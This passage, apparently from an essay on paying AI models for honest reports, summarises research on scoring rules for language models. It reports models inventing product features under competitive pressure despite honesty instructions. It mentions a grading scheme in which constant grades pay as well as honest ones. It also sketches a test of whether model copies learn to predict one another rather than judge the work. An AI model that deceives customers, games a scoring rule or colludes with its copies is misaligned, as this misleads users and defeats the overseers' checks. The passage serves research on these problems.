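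Models may not respond to a payment they haven't been trained on. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had language models write product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. A reputation penalty based on customers' complaints made them more honest when the system also prompted them to reconsider their behaviour after their reputation dropped. Merely stating the penalty rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

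A model may therefore be dishonest even when the payment rule makes honesty its best strategy. The same inattention might also keep a model from noticing loopholes in the rule, so good results with untrained models are weak evidence of what would happen after training. Some rules fail even without a hidden loophole. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an AI-assisted economics project that produced a peer-prediction scheme for grading that didn't depend on what the grader had observed. Always giving the same grade earned at least as much as grading honestly, and the system's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

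A more demanding test would train several copies of a model on the score over many rounds, rescoring them after each one. The questions would contain a cue that all the copies could easily spot, such as the length of a program, but that was unrelated to the right answer. The researchers would hide the answer key from both the models and the scoring system. If scores kept rising while accuracy fell, the models would have learned to predict one another instead of judging the work.
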